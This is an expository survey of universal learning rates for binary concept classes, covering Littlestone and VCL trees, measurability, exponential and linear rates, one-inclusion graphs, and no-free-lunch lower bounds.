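The theory of rates requires a learner whose errors have well-defined probabilities, though the learner need not be computable. In the statistical problem the points are random, so the position in the second game is random too. Bounding a learning curve requires assigning probabilities to events such as "the learner errs on example 2". A winning strategy that is known to exist only by the Gale-Stewart theorem could be so irregular that these probabilities are undefined. A universally measurable strategy is one for which they are defined under every distribution.

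Bousquet and colleagues impose a condition on H which guarantees that P_L has a universally measurable winning strategy in the second game whenever P_L has any winning strategy there. The domain X must be a Polish space, such as any countable set or Euclidean space, and a parameter θ from another Polish space must index the members of H. The label h(θ, x) must be a Borel function of θ and x together, meaning that the set of pairs (θ, x) with label 1 can be built from open sets by countably many elementary operations. Thresholds on the real line satisfy the condition with θ = t, and half-spaces satisfy it with their coefficients as θ. Hanneke and Moran adopt the same condition for noisy data.

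In the proof, P_L takes the first label that lowers the ordinal dimension. For this rule to be measurable, the set of positions whose dimension exceeds a given ordinal κ must be measurable. A position belongs to this set when, for some point x, both labels leave a dimension of at least κ. The set is therefore a union over all points x, of which there may be uncountably many, and an uncountable union of measurable sets can fail to be measurable. But the condition on H makes this union the projection of a well-behaved set, and such projections are measurable with respect to every probability distribution.

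The rest of the argument combines sets for all ordinals below κ, which is safe only if κ is countable, meaning that only countably many ordinals precede it. Countable ordinals go far beyond ω + 1. Every countable ordinal is the value of some position in infinite chess with only kings and pawns, according to a theorem in *Universality of Infinite Chess* (2026). The Kunen-Martin theorem from set theory implies that, under the condition on H, the ordinal dimension is countable if there is no infinite tree.

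The proof also needs P_L to have at most countably many possible replies in each round, which holds because P_L chooses between two labels. *Realizable Bayes-Consistency for General Metric Losses* (2026) applies the theorem to a similar game, in which the learner's side picks one of two proposed labels. Measurability is trivial for countable classes in PAC theory, but Bousquet and colleagues know of no simpler proof here even for such classes.

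They also describe a class for which measurability fails. It relies on the continuum hypothesis, the assumption that no set is larger than the integers but smaller than the real line. Under this assumption, the numbers in [0, 1] can be reordered so that every non-empty set of them has a first member and every number has only countably many predecessors. For each z, the classifier h_z outputs 1 at z and its predecessors, and 0 elsewhere. Each individual classifier is measurable, since it equals 1 only on a countable set.

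The class has no infinite Littlestone tree, and a simple learner succeeds in the online game. It predicts 1 at a point that precedes every point labelled 0 so far, and 0 otherwise. It errs only when it predicts 1 and the true label is 0. Each mistake is therefore at a point that precedes the previous mistake's point in the new order, which can happen only finitely many times.

Suppose the points are drawn uniformly from [0, 1] and all labeled 0. This distribution is realizable, because every classifier in the class has error zero. The learner errs on the first example, and it errs on the second exactly when x₂ precedes x₁. For a fixed x₁, only countably many values of x₂ precede it, so the probability of a mistake on the second example should be 0. For a fixed x₂, all but countably many values of x₁ come after it, so the same probability should be 1. The two calculations would have to agree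 if the event were measurable, so it is not measurable. The probability of a mistake on the second example is therefore undefined, even though the learner makes finitely many mistakes on every realizable sequence.

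## Exponential rates

Throughout this section, H has at least three members and satisfies the measurability condition. When H has no infinite Littlestone tree, the online learner of the previous section makes finitely many mistakes on every realizable sequence. Bousquet and colleagues turn it into a statistical learner whose expected error is at most C·e^(−cn) on every realizable distribution. No learner can achieve a rate faster than exponential, so e⁻ⁿ is the optimal rate for every such class.

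### The lower bound

The lower bound comes from Schuurmans's two-point argument, which uses two distributions that differ only in the label of a point b with probability ½. Every learner has an error of at least 2^(−n−2) on one of these distributions for infinitely many n. The argument holds for every class, with or without infinite trees, and for randomized learners.

If b has probability ε instead of ½, the same reasoning gives an error of at least ½ε(1 − ε)ⁿ at infinitely many n. For ε = 0.001, this bound is 0.0005 × 0.999ⁿ, which shrinks by a factor of only about e for every thousand examples. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, no learner has a single decay constant c that works for all distributions.

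### The smallest positive example

For some classes, a simple rule achieves the exponential rate without any game theory. One such class is the thresholds on the positive integers. The learner predicts 0 everywhere until it sees an example labeled 1, and from then on it places the threshold at the smallest such example seen so far.

This learner never wrongly predicts 1, because every point above a positive example is positive too. Its only errors are on positive points below the smallest one in the sample. Let s₁ < s₂ < … be the positive points that the distribution can produce, with probabilities p₁, p₂, and so on. The learner mislabels sⱼ exactly when the sample contains none of s₁, …, sⱼ, so

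E[er(ĥₙ)] = Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − p₁ − … − pⱼ)ⁿ ≤ (1 − p₁)ⁿ ≤ e^(−p₁n).

The constant c is thus the probability p₁ of the smallest positive point. If all labels are 0, the learner has error zero from the start.

The sum is also at most the area under the curve (1 − u)ⁿ between u = 0 and u = 1, which is 1/(n + 1). So the same learner has a linear bound that holds for every distribution and an exponential bound that depends on p₁. For p₁ = 0.05, the exponential bound is smaller from n = 88 on. At n = 200, it is 0.000035, compared with 0.005 for the linear bound.

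The linear bound still holds on the real line, but there may be no smallest positive point. If the positive examples are spread evenly upwards from the threshold, some probability always lies between the threshold and the smallest positive example seen.

Bousquet and colleagues extend the rule to lists of d natural numbers. A classifier in their class labels x as 1 when w·x ≥ b, where b and all weights in w are positive. The learner again predicts 0 until it sees a positive example. It then predicts 1 at every point that is at least as large, in every coordinate, as some weighted average of the positive examples. Any classifier in the class that fits the sample must label such a point 1, so the learner errs only on positive points.

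The paper proves that the learner makes finitely many mistakes. If it made infinitely many, each point it got wrong would be smaller in some coordinate than each earlier one. By Ramsey's theorem, an infinite subsequence of these points would then keep decreasing in the same coordinate, which is impossible because the coordinates are natural numbers.

Dickson's lemma gives a bound on the learning curve. Call a positive point minimal if no other positive point is at most as large in every coordinate. By the lemma, any set of lists of natural numbers has only finitely many minimal points, and the learner makes no errors once the sample contains all of them. If there are k minimal points, each with probability at least p, the expected error after n examples is at most k(1 − p)ⁿ. For example, suppose x has two coordinates, both at least 1, and its label is 1 when they add up to 4 or more. The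 minimal positive points are (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1). The learner doesn't need (2, 2), which is halfway between the other two. If (1, 3) and (3, 1) each have probability 0.05, the expected error is at most 2 × 0.95ⁿ, or 0.00007 at n = 200.

### The online learner on random data

For a general class without an infinite Littlestone tree, the learner is built from the online game. The game requires some member of H to fit the examples at every stage, and random data from a realizable distribution satisfy this requirement with probability one. For each k, H has a member with error at most 2⁻ᵏ, which errs somewhere in the first t examples with probability at most t·2⁻ᵏ. The probability that no member of H fits these examples is therefore at most t·2⁻ᵏ for every k, so it is zero.

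Let T be the round in which the online learner makes its last mistake. T is random, but it is finite with probability one. After t examples the learner holds a classifier ŷₜ, which it keeps until its next mistake. If ŷₜ has positive error, then with probability one a later example will reveal it, and so T > t. Therefore

P{er(ŷₜ) > 0} ≤ P{T > t} → 0.

The argument requires that the online learner make finitely many mistakes and change its classifier only when it errs. *Universal Rates for Multiclass Learning* (2023) points out that the rest of the proof needs nothing more, and so reuses it for problems with more than two labels. To ensure the second property, one can show an online learner only the examples on which it errs. These examples form a realizable sequence, so there are finitely many of them.

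### Why this is not yet a rate

The bound P{T > t} goes to zero, but possibly very slowly. An example is the class of functions that equal 1 at exactly one positive integer, with a deliberately inefficient learner that starts by predicting 1 everywhere. If its first mistake is at the point m, it keeps predicting 1 everywhere until it has made m mistakes, then predicts 0 everywhere. If it later makes a mistake at a point z, it predicts 1 only at z. It makes at most m + 1 mistakes on any realizable sequence, so it meets the requirements of the online game.

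Suppose that all labels are 0 and that a random point exceeds t with probability 1/log₂(t + 2). The distribution is realizable because a function whose only 1 is at a large enough point has error close to 0. After t examples, the learner still predicts 1 everywhere if the first point was larger than t, so its error is 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. Its expected error is therefore 1/log₂(t + 2), which is about 0.10 after a thousand examples and 0.05 after a million. The error falls even more slowly for distributions with heavier tails.

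### Batches and a majority vote

Suppose the learner knew a number t* such that ŷₜ* has positive error with probability at most 1/4. It could then split the sample into batches of t* examples, run the online learner afresh on each, and take a majority vote among the resulting classifiers. If more than half of them have zero error, so does the vote, because with probability one those classifiers are all correct on a new example.

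Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that the vote fails. For N independent events of equal probability, the fraction that occurs exceeds that probability by s or more with probability at most e^(−2Ns²). The vote fails only if at least half of the batch classifiers are imperfect, and each is imperfect with probability at most 1/4. With s = 1/4, the probability of failure is therefore at most e^(−N/8). The number of batches N is about n/t*, so this bound decreases exponentially in n.

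The clumsy learner is imperfect with probability exactly 1/4 after 14 examples, since log₂ 16 = 4. If we split 10,000 examples into 714 batches of 14 and train the learner on each batch, the vote fails with probability at most 2 × 10⁻³⁹. The same learner trained once on all 10,000 examples has expected error 0.075.

However, t* depends on the unknown distribution. The learner can avoid needing to know it by letting the batches grow, for instance by using √n batches of √n examples. Eventually, a classifier trained on a single batch has nonzero error with probability below 1/4, and from then on the vote fails with probability at most e^(−√n/8), which is fast but not exponential in n. If the batches grow more slowly, the exponent gets closer to n but stays of smaller order. For an exact exponential rate, the batch size must stop growing, so the learner has to find a suitable size from the data.

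### Estimating the batch size

Bousquet and colleagues' algorithm uses half of the sample for training and the other half for testing:

1. For each batch size t up to n/2, cut the first half into ⌊n/(2t)⌋ batches of t examples and run the online learner on each.
2. Let êₜ be the fraction of these classifiers that make at least one mistake on the second half.
3. Choose t̂ as the smallest t with êₜ < 1/4.
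4. Output the majority vote of the classifiers trained on batches of size t̂.

The proof uses two thresholds, 1/8 and 3/8, on either side of the cutoff of 1/4. Let t* now be a batch size at which the online learner is imperfect with probability at most 1/8. Such a size exists because this probability goes to zero as the batch size grows. The algorithm does not use t*. A batch size is good if it is at most t* and the learner is imperfect at that size with probability at most 3/8. The proof shows that, except with exponentially small probability, t̂ is good and the vote succeeds for every good size.

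First, t̂ is unlikely to exceed t*. It can do so only if t* fails the test. A perfect classifier makes no mistakes on the second half, so t* fails only if at least a quarter of the classifiers of size t* are imperfect. The expected fraction of imperfect classifiers is at most 1/8.

Second, t̂ is unlikely to be a size below t* at which the learner is imperfect with probability above 3/8. Some imperfect classifiers may have errors too small to show up on the second half. However, there are fewer than t* such sizes, and at each one the probability of an error above ε approaches the probability of a positive error as ε goes to zero. So for some ε > 0, the error exceeds ε with probability above 5/16 at all of these sizes. By Hoeffding's inequality, at least a quarter of the classifiers then have an error above ε, except with exponentially small probability. Each of these classifiers makes no mistake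 on the second half with probability at most (1 − ε)^(n/2), and a union bound limits the probability that any of them does so.

Third, at a good size, more than 7/16 of the classifiers are unlikely to be imperfect, and if at most 7/16 are, a majority are perfect. Because t̂ depends on the data, the proof takes a union bound over the good sizes, of which there are at most t*.

Hoeffding's inequality enters once in each step. With N = ⌊n/(2t*)⌋, the smallest number of batches at any size up to t*, the bounds are:

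| Unlikely event | Expected fraction | Fraction required | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| t* fails the test | imperfect: at most 1/8 | at least 1/4 | e^(−N/32) |
| too few detectable errors at a bad size | error above ε: more than 5/16 | less than 1/4 | e^(−N/128) |
| too many imperfect voters at a good size | imperfect: at most 3/8 | more than 7/16 | e^(−N/128) |

Adding everything up gives

P{er(ĥₙ) > 0} ≤ e^(−N/32) + t*·(n/2)·(1 − ε)^(n/2) + 2t*·e^(−N/128).

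Each term falls exponentially in n, and the expected error is at most this probability. Any three increasing thresholds below ½ would work, because the argument requires only that the lowest pass the test with a margin and the highest still leave a perfect majority.

For the clumsy learner on the heavy-tailed distribution, t* = 254 and the good sizes run from 5 to 254. As n grows, t̂ settles on 14 or 15, where the probability of an imperfect classifier crosses 1/4. The bound far overstates the algorithm's error, and its last term alone stays above 1 until n is about 400,000. But here an imperfect classifier mislabels every test example, so the vote is perfect as soon as any batch size passes.

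The test requires noise-free labels, since otherwise even the best classifier would make mistakes on the second half. Hanneke and Moran prove that without realizability, only finite classes keep the exact rate e⁻ⁿ, while infinite classes without an infinite Littlestone tree come arbitrarily close to it.

### Eventually correct learning

Bousquet and colleagues call a learning algorithm eventually correct if, on every realizable distribution, the probability that its output has positive error goes to zero. They prove that the following are equivalent:

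- H has no infinite Littlestone tree.
- H has an eventually correct learner.
- H has an eventually correct learner for which that probability is at most C·e^(−cn), with constants that may depend on the distribution.
- H has optimal rate e⁻ⁿ.

The first statement implies the second by the online learner. The second implies the third by the batch algorithm, which works with any eventually correct learner in place of the online one. The third and the lower bound immediately imply the fourth. The fourth implies the first because an infinite Littlestone tree makes every learner's error at least of order 1/n on some distribution, a fact from the theory of linear rates.

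So if any learner for H becomes perfect with probability tending to one, however slowly, another does so exponentially fast. The second learner's probabilities of being imperfect have a finite sum over sample sizes, so by the Borel-Cantelli lemma it is, with probability one, perfect at all but finitely many sample sizes. One generally cannot tell from the sample whether that point has been reached. With the smallest-positive learner, for example, a smaller positive point may still turn up.

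Schuurmans had found the boundary between exponential and slower rates for one kind of class, the concept chain. In a chain, one of any two classifiers is at least as large as the other at every point, as with thresholds. A chain has an exponential rate exactly when it is nowhere dense, meaning that it has no infinite subset in which a third member lies between any two. Thresholds on the integers are nowhere dense, but thresholds on the real line are not. A chain contains such a dense subset exactly when it has an infinite Littlestone tree. Schuurmans asked whether the boundary could be described for all classes, which the equivalence does.

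### Outputs outside the class, and computation

The learner's output need not belong to H. For example, the smallest-positive learner starts with the function that is 0 everywhere, which is not a threshold at any positive integer. This helps when all labels are 0, a case in which some rules that must choose a member of H, as ERM does, achieve only a rate of 1/n on this class, as Hanneke and Xu (2024) show in *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization*. The online learner predicts each label from the winning strategy's reply at that point, and no single member of H has to agree with all these predictions. A majority vote of functions in H can also fall outside H. For example, if H consists of the functions that equal 1 at exactly two positive integers, the majority vote of the three functions with 1s at {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} equals 1 at three integers.

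Kalociński and Steifer study a looser requirement for the online game. They call a learner proper if, on any finite set of points, each classifier it outputs agrees with some member of H. The all-zero function meets this requirement for thresholds on the positive integers, but a function with three 1s fails it for the class of functions with exactly two 1s. They construct a class that a program can list, and show that some program makes finitely many mistakes on every realizable sequence for this class but no proper program does.

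The batch algorithm needs little computation if each prediction of the online learner does. With 10,000 examples, trying every batch size means training about 43,000 classifiers and making at most about 217 million test predictions, and the algorithm can stop at the first size that passes. But the proof does not show that the online learner's predictions can be computed quickly, or at all. *Realizable Bayes-Consistency for General Metric Losses* makes the same distinction for its own learning rule, whose steps are concrete once a winning strategy is available. The strategy can be described by induction on the ordinal dimension, but that description need not give an efficient procedure. The online learner is not computable for the class on which Kalociński and Steifer proved that no program makes only finitely many mistakes. Their result concerns the online game and does not by itself rule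 out a program with an exponential rate on random data.

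## Linear rates

If H has an infinite Littlestone tree, no learner's error can fall faster than 1/n on every realizable distribution. Classes without such a tree have exponential rates, so no optimal rate lies between exponential and 1/n. Bousquet and colleagues prove the lower bound by using the tree to build one distribution that is hard at infinitely many sample sizes. They then show that 1/n is achievable exactly when H has no infinite VCL tree. This result makes the same background assumptions about H as the one for exponential rates.

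### Guessing beyond the data

A random infinite branch of an infinite Littlestone tree can be chosen by starting at the root and tossing a fair coin at each node to decide which way to go. The branch defines a distribution that gives the node at depth k probability 2^(−k−1), with the root at depth 0, and labels each node by the edge the branch takes out of it. This distribution is realizable for every outcome of the coin tosses, because for every m some member of H agrees with the branch down to depth m, and all the deeper nodes together have probability 2^(−m−1).

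One example for thresholds on the real line is the tree that repeatedly halves the interval from 0 to 1. Each branch converges to a number t, and the coin tosses determine its binary digits. If t = 0.3, the point ½ has probability ½ and label 1, the point ¼ has probability ¼ and label 0, and the next two points, 3/8 and 5/16, both have label 1. A sample of n examples typically reaches a depth of about log₂ n, so it determines only about that many binary digits of t.

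Suppose the test point is the node at depth k, which has probability 2^(−k−1), and all n training examples lie higher up, which has probability (1 − 2^(−k))ⁿ. The data and the test point may show how the branch runs down to depth k. They contain nothing about the coin toss at depth k itself, and that toss is the label to predict. The learner is wrong with probability ½, so its error, averaged over all branches, is at least

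2^(−k−2) · (1 − 2^(−k))ⁿ.

This holds for every k, and the proof takes k = ⌈1 + log₂ n⌉. Then 2^(−k) lies between 1/(4n) and 1/(2n), the second factor is at least ½, and the product exceeds 1/(32n).

For n = 1000 this gives k = 11. The test point is at depth 11 with probability 2⁻¹² ≈ 0.00024, and all 1000 examples lie above it with probability 0.61. Half the product is about 7.5 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ for the bound 1/(32n). Summing over all depths gives an average error of at least 3.6 × 10⁻⁴, or about 0.36/n.

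### One branch for infinitely many sample sizes

Averaging over branches does not yet give a single hard branch, because a different branch could be hard at each n, as happens in Antos and Lugosi's class of functions with a single 1.

On every branch, mistakes at depth k add at most 2^(−k−1) to the error, because that is the probability of the node, and for the chosen k this is at most 1/(4n). Since these contributions average more than 1/(32n) over the branches, at least one branch in 16 must have an error above 1/(64n), and this is true at every n.

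For every N, the set of branches that are hard at some sample size beyond N has probability at least 1/16. As N grows, this set shrinks to the set of branches that are hard at infinitely many sample sizes, which therefore also has probability at least 1/16. Any branch in that set gives a single distribution of the required kind. Bousquet and colleagues keep the better constant by applying Fatou's lemma, a standard result on averages and limits, to the errors themselves. They show that for every learner, some realizable distribution has E[er(ĥₙ)] ≥ 1/(32n) for infinitely many n.

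The standard PAC lower bound uses points of probability 1/n, so it needs a new distribution for each n. A single distribution on a branch has a point of roughly that probability for every n. This point has probability 0.00024 at a thousand examples and 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ at a million, where it is the node at depth 21.

The construction has a weakness if the learner also has unlabelled objects. When all the points in the tree are different, only one path leads to each node, so an unlabelled point at depth 5 reveals the labels of the five nodes above it. A learner with many unlabelled objects could work out the branch this way. In the later paper *Fine-Grained Distribution-Dependent Learning Curves*, Bousquet and colleagues remove this weakness for classes of finite VCL dimension, where infinite trees with k points at every node exist only up to some k. For these classes, they find a distribution over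 objects that depends only on H and stays hard for every learner once the right labels are attached.

Thresholds show why such a distribution can exist. If the objects are uniform on [0, 1], they carry no information about the threshold t. If t is also uniform, the best learner puts its threshold halfway between the largest object with label 0 and the smallest with label 1. Its average error is exactly 1/(2n + 4), even if it knows the distribution of the objects.

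### What Schuurmans had proved

Schuurmans found in 1997 that for concept chains, where any two classifiers are nested, a dense chain forces a rate of roughly 1/n. A chain cannot shatter two points, because the labellings 01 and 10 would have to come from two classifiers that are not nested. Its VC dimension is therefore at most 1, and its rate is never slower than linear.

For dense chains, Schuurmans proved a lower bound of n^(−(1+ε)) for every ε > 0, and a lower bound of 1/n only under further conditions. The general bound allowed rates such as 1/(n ln n), which is faster than 1/n but eventually slower than every n^(−(1+ε)). The random branch argument excludes such rates for every class with an infinite Littlestone tree, which includes all dense chains.

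### VCL trees

If H has finite VC dimension V, the PAC bound V/n provides the matching upper bound. Some classes of infinite VC dimension also have linear rates, but those with an infinite VCL tree require arbitrarily slow rates.

The nodes of a VCL tree are sets that gain a point at each level, with a branch for every labelling of the set, so the tree widens quickly:

| Depth | Nodes at this depth | Points in each node | Branches from each node |
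|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 64 | 4 | 16 |

For every finite path, some member of H must agree with its labels. For the path 1, 01, 110, that member labels the top point 1, the pair below it 0 and 1, and the triple below that 1, 1 and 0. Every node on an infinite path is therefore a shattered set, even after all the labels above it are fixed.

The node sizes need not be exactly 1, 2, 3 and so on. Bousquet and colleagues note that any finite sizes work if they are unbounded along each infinite path, because one can thin out such a tree until it has the standard form. *Look buddy, it's transient, shifting like water* (2026) uses finite trees with freely chosen node sizes to bound a learner's mistakes when the data distribution changes a limited number of times.

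A class of VC dimension V has no VCL tree with more than V levels. The following class H, also from Bousquet and colleagues, has infinite VC dimension but no infinite VCL tree. Its domain is the real line together with a separate block of m points for each m = 1, 2, 3, …. Its members are the thresholds on the line, which are 0 on all the blocks, and the functions that equal 1 on some subset of a single block and 0 everywhere else. H shatters every block, so its VC dimension is infinite. The root of any VCL tree for H is a single point x. If x is on the line, only thresholds remain on the branch where x is labeled 1, and they shatter no pair. If x is in the block of size m, only subsets of that block remain on that branch, and they shatter at most m points. The tree therefore stops on that side in both cases. The thresholds give H an infinite Littlestone tree, so its optimal rate is 1/n, although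 PAC theory gives no rate for it.

### Ruling out one labelling

If H has no infinite Littlestone tree, an online learner eventually rules out one of the two labels at every point, and so knows the correct one. If H has an infinite Littlestone tree, no learner can guarantee this. The learner of Bousquet and colleagues instead finds, for some k and every k-tuple of points, one labelling that will never appear in the data.

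It comes from another Gale-Stewart game between P_A and P_L. The rules are those of the game behind the online learner, except that in round k P_A names k points instead of one and P_L chooses labels for all of them. An infinite VCL tree is a winning strategy for P_A, so if there is none, P_L has a winning strategy, and the measurability condition on H again guarantees a universally measurable one. The learner runs it on the stream of examples:

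1. It starts with k = 1 and an empty record.
2. After each new example, it looks at the last k examples and finds the labelling that the strategy would choose for their points, given the record.
3. If the true labels are exactly that labelling, it adds the k examples to the record as the next round of the game and raises k by one. Otherwise it changes nothing.

The record can grow only finitely many times, for the same reason that the online learner makes only finitely many mistakes, so k eventually stops at a finite value. From then on, the strategy assigns to every k points a labelling that those points never have when they appear as k consecutive examples. Bousquet and colleagues call this assignment a pattern-avoidance function.

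For thresholds on the real line, suppose P_L chooses label 1 in the first round. Until the stream contains an example with label 1, the learner has k = 1 and excludes label 1 at every point. The first such example moves the learner to k = 2. For any two points, P_L then chooses 1 for the smaller and 0 for the larger. No threshold can produce this pattern, so the record never grows again.

In the class with blocks, k depends on the data. Suppose the first example with label 1 falls in the block of size 10. P_L can then win at once whenever P_A names a point outside this block, repeats a point or returns to one in the record, because one label for that point is impossible. Every recorded round therefore needs new points from the block, and four recorded rounds use up all 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 of them. So k is at most 5 here, but a larger block allows a larger k, and no limit on k can be set before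 seeing the data.

The pattern error of such a function on random data is the probability that k new examples carry exactly the excluded labels. The probability that the pattern error is positive after t examples goes to zero as t grows, by the same argument used to show that the online learner eventually becomes perfect.

Once the pattern error is zero, the learning problem resembles one with a small VC dimension. Given n points, one can list all the labellings that contain no excluded pattern on any k of the points, in any order. With probability one, the true labelling is on this list. Every set of k points lacks at least one labelling, so the list shatters no such set and has VC dimension at most k − 1. With k = 3 and ten points, the list has at most 56 of the 1,024 possible labellings, which is the number that intervals produce on ten points.

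The list exists only for a given finite set of points, and its labellings need not extend to classifiers on the whole domain. Hanneke and Moran describe this with a partial concept class, whose functions may be undefined at some points. There is no class of ordinary functions to search for a good fit, so the next step needs a predictor that uses only lists of labellings.

### The one-inclusion graph

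*Predicting {0,1}-Functions on Randomly Drawn Points* (Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth, 1994) introduced the one-inclusion graph algorithm. It takes n points, all labelled except one test point, and the list of possible labellings of the n points. It builds a graph whose vertices are these labellings, with an edge between any two that differ at exactly one point.

With three points and the labelling 101 excluded, seven labellings remain. They form a graph with nine edges, where an edge joins two labellings that differ at exactly one point. Suppose the second point is the test point. If the first and third points both have label 1, only 111 is possible, so the prediction is 1. If the first has label 1 and the third has label 0, both 100 and 110 are possible, and there is a tie. The two candidates in a tie differ only at the test point, so an edge always joins them. The predictor settles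 all ties beforehand by giving each edge a direction, and it predicts the test point's label in the labelling the edge points to. The directions may depend on the points but not on which of them is the test point.

Two simple ways to choose directions are to break every tie in favour of 0 or to break every tie in favour of 1. The table shows the number of mistakes when each of the three points is used in turn as the test point.

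| True labelling | Mistakes if ties go to 0 | Mistakes if ties go to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 3 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 010 | 1 | 2 |
| 001 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 2 | 1 |
| 011 | 2 | 1 |
| 111 | 2 | 0 |

The number of mistakes for a true labelling is the number of edges pointing away from it. Each of the nine edges causes one mistake for one of its two ends, so both columns add up to nine. Since there are only seven labellings, some labelling must have at least two mistakes. Breaking ties in favour of 0 never causes more than two, while breaking them in favour of 1 gets all three points wrong when the true labelling is 000.

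For a list of VC dimension d, some choice of directions leaves every labelling with at most d outgoing edges. The proof first shows that the graph has at most d times as many edges as vertices, a bound that *When are epsilon-nets small?* (2017) attributes to the shifting method. Shifting at a point changes its label from 1 to 0 in every labelling for which the result is not already on the list. This keeps the number of labellings the same, never reduces the number of edges and never raises the VC dimension. After enough shifts, turning any 1 into a 0 always gives another labelling on the list. The points labelled 1 in any one labelling then form a shattered set, so there are at most d of them. Each edge joins a labelling to one with a single 1 removed, so counting each edge at the end with the extra 1 gives at most d edges per labelling. In the example, shifting at the second point turns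 111 into 101. The new list contains every labelling with at most two 1s and again has nine edges.

The same limit holds for every subgraph. If each vertex has d slots, any set of edges has at least as many slots at its endpoints as it has edges. By Hall's marriage theorem, each edge can therefore be given its own slot at one of its endpoints and directed away from that endpoint.

The predictor therefore errs on at most d of the n points when each is used in turn as the test point. In a random sample, every point is equally likely to be the test point, so the expected error is at most d/n. For a pattern-avoidance function with zero pattern error, this bound is at most (k − 1)/n.

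*Shifting* (Rubinstein, Bartlett and Rubinstein, 2008) lowered the bound on edges per vertex from d to a slightly smaller number, which for three points and d = 2 is 9/7, the ratio in the example. The improvement must be small for large samples, because *The one-inclusion graph algorithm is near-optimal for the prediction model of learning* (Li, Long and Srinivasan) had shown that the bound d/n on the expected error is within a factor 1 + o(1) of the best possible for any algorithm. Warmuth conjectured that the predictor is also optimal for achieving a small error with high probability, but *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal* (2022) refutes this. Universal rates concern the expected error, so the refutation does not affect them.

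Running the predictor directly takes a lot of computation. With k = 3 and 1,000 points, the graph can have 500,501 vertices, and each new test point requires a new graph.

### The complete learner

The learner still does not know how many examples it takes to obtain a pattern-avoidance function with zero pattern error. Bousquet and colleagues solve this as they do for exponential rates, by estimating a batch size from the data:

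1. Choose the batch size by the same test as before, but train pattern-avoidance functions on the first quarter of the sample and test them on the second quarter.
2. For each function trained at that batch size, run the one-inclusion predictor with the second half of the sample as its training data.
3. Output the majority vote of these predictors.

Let t* be a batch size at which the pattern error is positive with probability at most 1/8. As before, except with exponentially small probability, the chosen size is at most t* and at least 9/16 of the functions have zero pattern error.

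The vote needs a different argument from the one for exponential rates. There, most of the voters were perfect, and so the vote was too. Here even a good voter errs now and then. If the vote is wrong on a new example, at least half of the voters are wrong. Since at least 9/16 are good, at least 1/16 of all voters must be both good and wrong. By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most 16 times the expected fraction of good voters that err. Each good voter errs with probability at most k/(⌊n/2⌋ + 2), and k is at most t* + 1, because the record can grow at most once per example. The result is

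E[er(ĥₙ)] ≤ C·e^(−cn) + t*·e^(−⌊n/(4t*)⌋/128) + 16(t* + 1)/(⌊n/2⌋ + 2).

The first two terms fall exponentially, and the last is about 32(t* + 1)/n. For t* = 9 and n = 100,000, the last term is 0.0032, while the lower bound 1/(32n) is 3.1 × 10⁻⁷. The constants differ greatly, but both bounds fall as 1/n, so 1/n is the optimal rate for every class that has an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree.

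## Arbitrarily slow rates

The remaining classes have an infinite VCL tree. As with every class in the theory, some learner's error goes to zero on every realizable distribution. For these classes, however, no rate holds for all such distributions. Statisticians had proved the convergence long before, without using trees or concept classes. The absence of a rate follows from a construction that extends the random branch of the previous section.

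### Learners that always converge

The Bayes error of a distribution is the lowest error that any classifier can have on it. It is zero for every realizable distribution and usually positive when labels are noisy. A learner is universally consistent if its expected error tends to the Bayes error on every distribution. Charles Stone proved in 1977 that such learners exist.

Stone's theorem covers learners that predict the label of x by a weighted vote of the training examples. As n grows, the weight must concentrate on examples close to x, and the weight on any single example must shrink to zero. A third, technical condition keeps rare regions of the domain from having too much influence. In Euclidean space, a majority vote among the k nearest examples meets all three conditions if k grows with n but more slowly than n. For example, with k = √n and 10,000 training examples, the learner predicts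 the majority label of the nearest 100.

Such a method can work even when points with different labels lie arbitrarily close together. Suppose that x is, with probability ½, a uniform random number between 0 and 1, and otherwise a rational number from a fixed list, the i-th with overall probability 2^(−i−1). The label is 1 exactly when x is rational. Even copying the label of the single nearest example works here. The first ten rationals on the list carry 99.9% of the probability of label 1, so a large sample very likely contains them, and a test point equal to one of them has an identical example as its nearest neighbour. Irrational examples fill the gaps between the rational ones, so an irrational test point nearly always has an irrational nearest neighbour.

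Nearest neighbours require only a notion of distance, but in infinite-dimensional spaces the vote among k neighbours can fail. Hanneke, Kontorovich and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Bayes consistency in metric spaces*, gave a learner called OptiNet that avoids the problem:

1. For a given distance γ, it picks training points that are at least γ apart, until it can add no more.
2. It gives each chosen point the majority label among the training points closest to it.
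3. It classifies a new point by the label of the nearest chosen point.

OptiNet tries every distance between two training points as γ and keeps the one with the smallest error bound. The bound increases with the number of mistakes on the sample and the number of chosen points. This takes a number of steps proportional to n².

OptiNet is universally consistent in every separable metric space, meaning one with a countable set of points that come arbitrarily close to every other point. Universal learning theory assumes a separable domain, so this result covers all its concept classes. Hanneke and colleagues also showed that OptiNet works in non-separable spaces if every probability distribution is concentrated on a separable part of the space, and that no learner is universally consistent where this condition fails. Set theorists widely believe that the standard axioms neither prove nor refute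 the existence of spaces where it fails.

### No free lunch

A universally consistent learner does not use H, so it converges even when H contains every classifier. No learner has a guaranteed rate for that class, by a no-free-lunch theorem that Bousquet and colleagues cite from Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi (1996).

When the VC dimension is infinite, the PAC lower bound shows that every learner does badly on some distribution at any given sample size n, but that distribution may change with n. In the no-free-lunch theorem, the distribution is the same for all n. For any learner and any decreasing sequence aₙ that tends to zero and starts at 1/16 or less, there is a noise-free distribution on which the learner's expected error is at least aₙ for every n. If aₙ = 1/(16 log₂(2n)), for example, the expected error after a million examples is still at least 0.0029.

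The proof uses the positive integers as objects, with decreasing probabilities p₁, p₂, …, and labels each one by a fair coin toss. It chooses the probabilities so that, for every n, the integers beyond n have total probability at least 8aₙ and at least 32n·pₙ₊₁. A sample of n examples contains at most n different integers, so, because the probabilities decrease, the unseen integers have total probability at least 8aₙ. The learner gets about half of that wrong. The second condition spreads the unseen probability over many small pieces, so the chance that lucky guesses bring the error below 2aₙ is at most e^(−2n). These chances add up to less than 0.16 over all n, so with probability above 0.84 the error is at least 2aₙ at every sample size. Some fixed labelling must then have expected error at least aₙ at every n.

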